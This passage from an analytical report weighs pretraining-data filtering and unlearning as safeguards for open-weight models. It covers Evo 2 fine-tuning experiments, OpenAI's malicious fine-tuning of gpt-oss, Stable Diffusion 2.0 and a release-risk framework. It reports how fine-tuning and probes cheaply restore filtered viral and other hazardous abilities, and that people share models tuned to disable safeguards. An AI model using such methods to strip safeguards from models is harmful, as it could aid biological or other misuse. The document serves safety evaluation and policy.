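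Recovery was much weaker when Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family. In one family, 1,000 training steps lowered the average perplexity by about 20%, but it stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Training Evo 2 on some of the viruses missing from its original training data helped mainly with their close relatives, whose genomes are similar, and Black and colleagues found only a small gain on other viruses. This pattern fits missing knowledge better than suppressed knowledge, because training an unlearned language model on some of the suppressed facts tends to bring back others, even unrelated ones. The comparison is indirect because the experiments use different kinds of model and different measures. The Evo 2 result is also limited reassurance for a developer, since many viral genomes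 are public and an attacker may need only a few relatives of the virus they care about.

Wei and colleagues also tested predictions of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. After 2,000 steps, which cost about $116 by the same assumption, the average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That was close to the figure for ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But ESM-2 is a protein model with a different design and training data, so it is a poor substitute for an unfiltered Evo 2. The averages also ignore the sign of each correlation, so a backwards ranking of the mutations counts as much as a correct one.

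An attacker might not need to fine-tune the model. Wei and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a prediction. They trained it on measurements of some mutations and tested it on others. They report that the probe made the filtered Evo 2 about as accurate as a model trained without filtering, and suggest that the filtered model's activations may already contain the dangerous information. However, the probe was trained and tested on mutations in the same viral proteins, so general knowledge of how proteins work, combined with the training measurements, might have been enough to reach that accuracy.

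### What users did with biological models

The first Evo model was trained without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) reported that within weeks of its release, researchers outside the development team had fine-tuned it on data from a harmless family of human viruses.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, quotes this report in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* and concludes that users can already bypass the safeguard. The episode is good evidence that people will quickly add excluded data to an open model. But the quoted passage includes no measurement of what the model could do afterwards, so it is only anecdotal evidence that the lost ability came back.

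Users who want a biological model without such a safeguard can usually choose another. CSIS cites a survey by the research institute Epoch AI that found safeguards of any kind in fewer than 3% of 370 biological models. Filtering one model therefore protects only against what that model does better than the rest.

The protein model ESM3-open is one of the exceptions. Black and colleagues quote its developers as saying they removed sequences unique to viruses, along with viral and other sequences on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The developers also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. In their own tests, filtering made predictions about mutations in viral proteins much worse but barely affected predictions for other proteins. They tested the model as released, not after an attack. In the controlled experiments with protein models,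 fine-tuning reversed similar losses for less than $80.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers can also attack a model themselves before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight language model. The researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they let the model browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems.

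The resulting models did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI offered only through its own services. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both areas. Its safety policy assumes that a model at the "High" level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI writes that these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

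o3 was a demanding standard for capability but a generous one for safety. According to CSIS, it outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory work. When OpenAI published its safety assessment of o3 in April 2025, it expected its models to reach the High level in biology soon. In July, a month before the release of gpt-oss, it began treating another of its products as High, as a precaution. An open model could therefore fall short of o3 and still give considerable help to someone with bad intentions.

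According to its model card, gpt-oss was also pretrained on data from which OpenAI had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite the malicious fine-tuning study as a case in which filtering was ineffective. They suggest that success may depend on how a developer filters the data, but say comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

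The comparisons with o3 and other open models cannot isolate the filter's effect because they do not include a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data. The biology model could also look up missing facts on the web, and O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtered models use supplied text well. The knowledge behind a good result might therefore have come from the model's weights, the web or the new training, while a poor result might be due to limited general ability instead of the filter.

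These distinctions matter less for the decision about release. OpenAI needed to know what a skilled attacker could get out of the model by any means, and letting the model browse the web made the test more realistic. The result is still an estimate of the worst case, because an attacker might find a better method than OpenAI did.

Few developers seem to have followed this example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published results from malicious fine-tuning before its release.

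### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after filtering explicit images out of its training data. Two weeks later it released version 2.1. The company said the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing people, so it had trained version 2.0 further with a looser filter that was still meant to exclude explicit images. Stability AI was one of the first to put filtered material back by further training, though its aim was to restore a harmless ability.

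Users' responses to the removal of explicit images are less well documented. Emad Mostaque said they could fine-tune the model on such images themselves, but he was not reporting that anyone had. Accounts of hobbyists restoring the content to version 2.0 are mostly anecdotal and do not establish how much training it took or how well the results compared with those of an unfiltered model.

The misuse of open image generators in general is much better established. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. We can't tell from this how many of the people responsible had to undo a filter. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion were already public, so anyone who wanted explicit images could keep using those instead of undoing the filter on version 2.0. Researchers were still running experiments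 on versions 1.4 and 1.5 in 2026. A filter on a new model gives little protection while an unfiltered model of similar quality remains available.

People also share fine-tuned models. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Most of these were probably fine-tuned to stop the model from refusing requests, not to restore missing knowledge, but in both cases, once one person shares the fine-tuned model, everyone else can download it without repeating the training.

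### Guidance for open-weight releases

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) favours filtering over unlearning but does not rely on either. It sets out recommendations from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, because users cannot reactivate an ability that a model never learned. Users can still teach the model that ability, and the Evo 2 experiments suggest that they can do so with few resources when the data is public.

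The framework also states that filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks, which is slightly too favourable. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered the MMLU score by almost two points, and Stability AI's first filter made its model worse at drawing people. Tse and colleagues do acknowledge that a filtered model can use dangerous information from a search tool or a prompt, and they recommend combining filtering with other defences.

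They are more critical of unlearning. They cite the finding by Łucki and colleagues that ten unrelated examples can undo it, and conclude that current methods hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They add that even successful unlearning has the same weakness as filtering when a user supplies the missing material. They also mention recent attempts to confine knowledge to removable modules, but note that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

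Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can build a durable safeguard. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they consider filtering much less useful against general tendencies such as toxicity. They say the same of narrow scientific topics, citing the Evo 2 results of Wei and colleagues. That may be because a model can learn a narrow topic quickly from the related material that remains. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap heavily, as in attacking and defending computer systems.

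Tse and colleagues want developers who release an open model to judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, not by how it behaves when first downloaded. They consider worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning necessary, and say the tests should also cover other changes, such as compressing the model or editing its weights. Developers would then credit a filter or an unlearning method only with the protection that remains after the attack.

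Under the framework, developers should also compare a model with what is already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If similar models are already public, releasing another adds little risk. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each looks acceptable alone, so developers should periodically review the total risk.

Tse and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages or giving access only to approved users when the remaining risk is tolerable only with further precautions. They recommend suspending the release when the risk crosses a red line. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say whether those evaluations included malicious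 fine-tuning.
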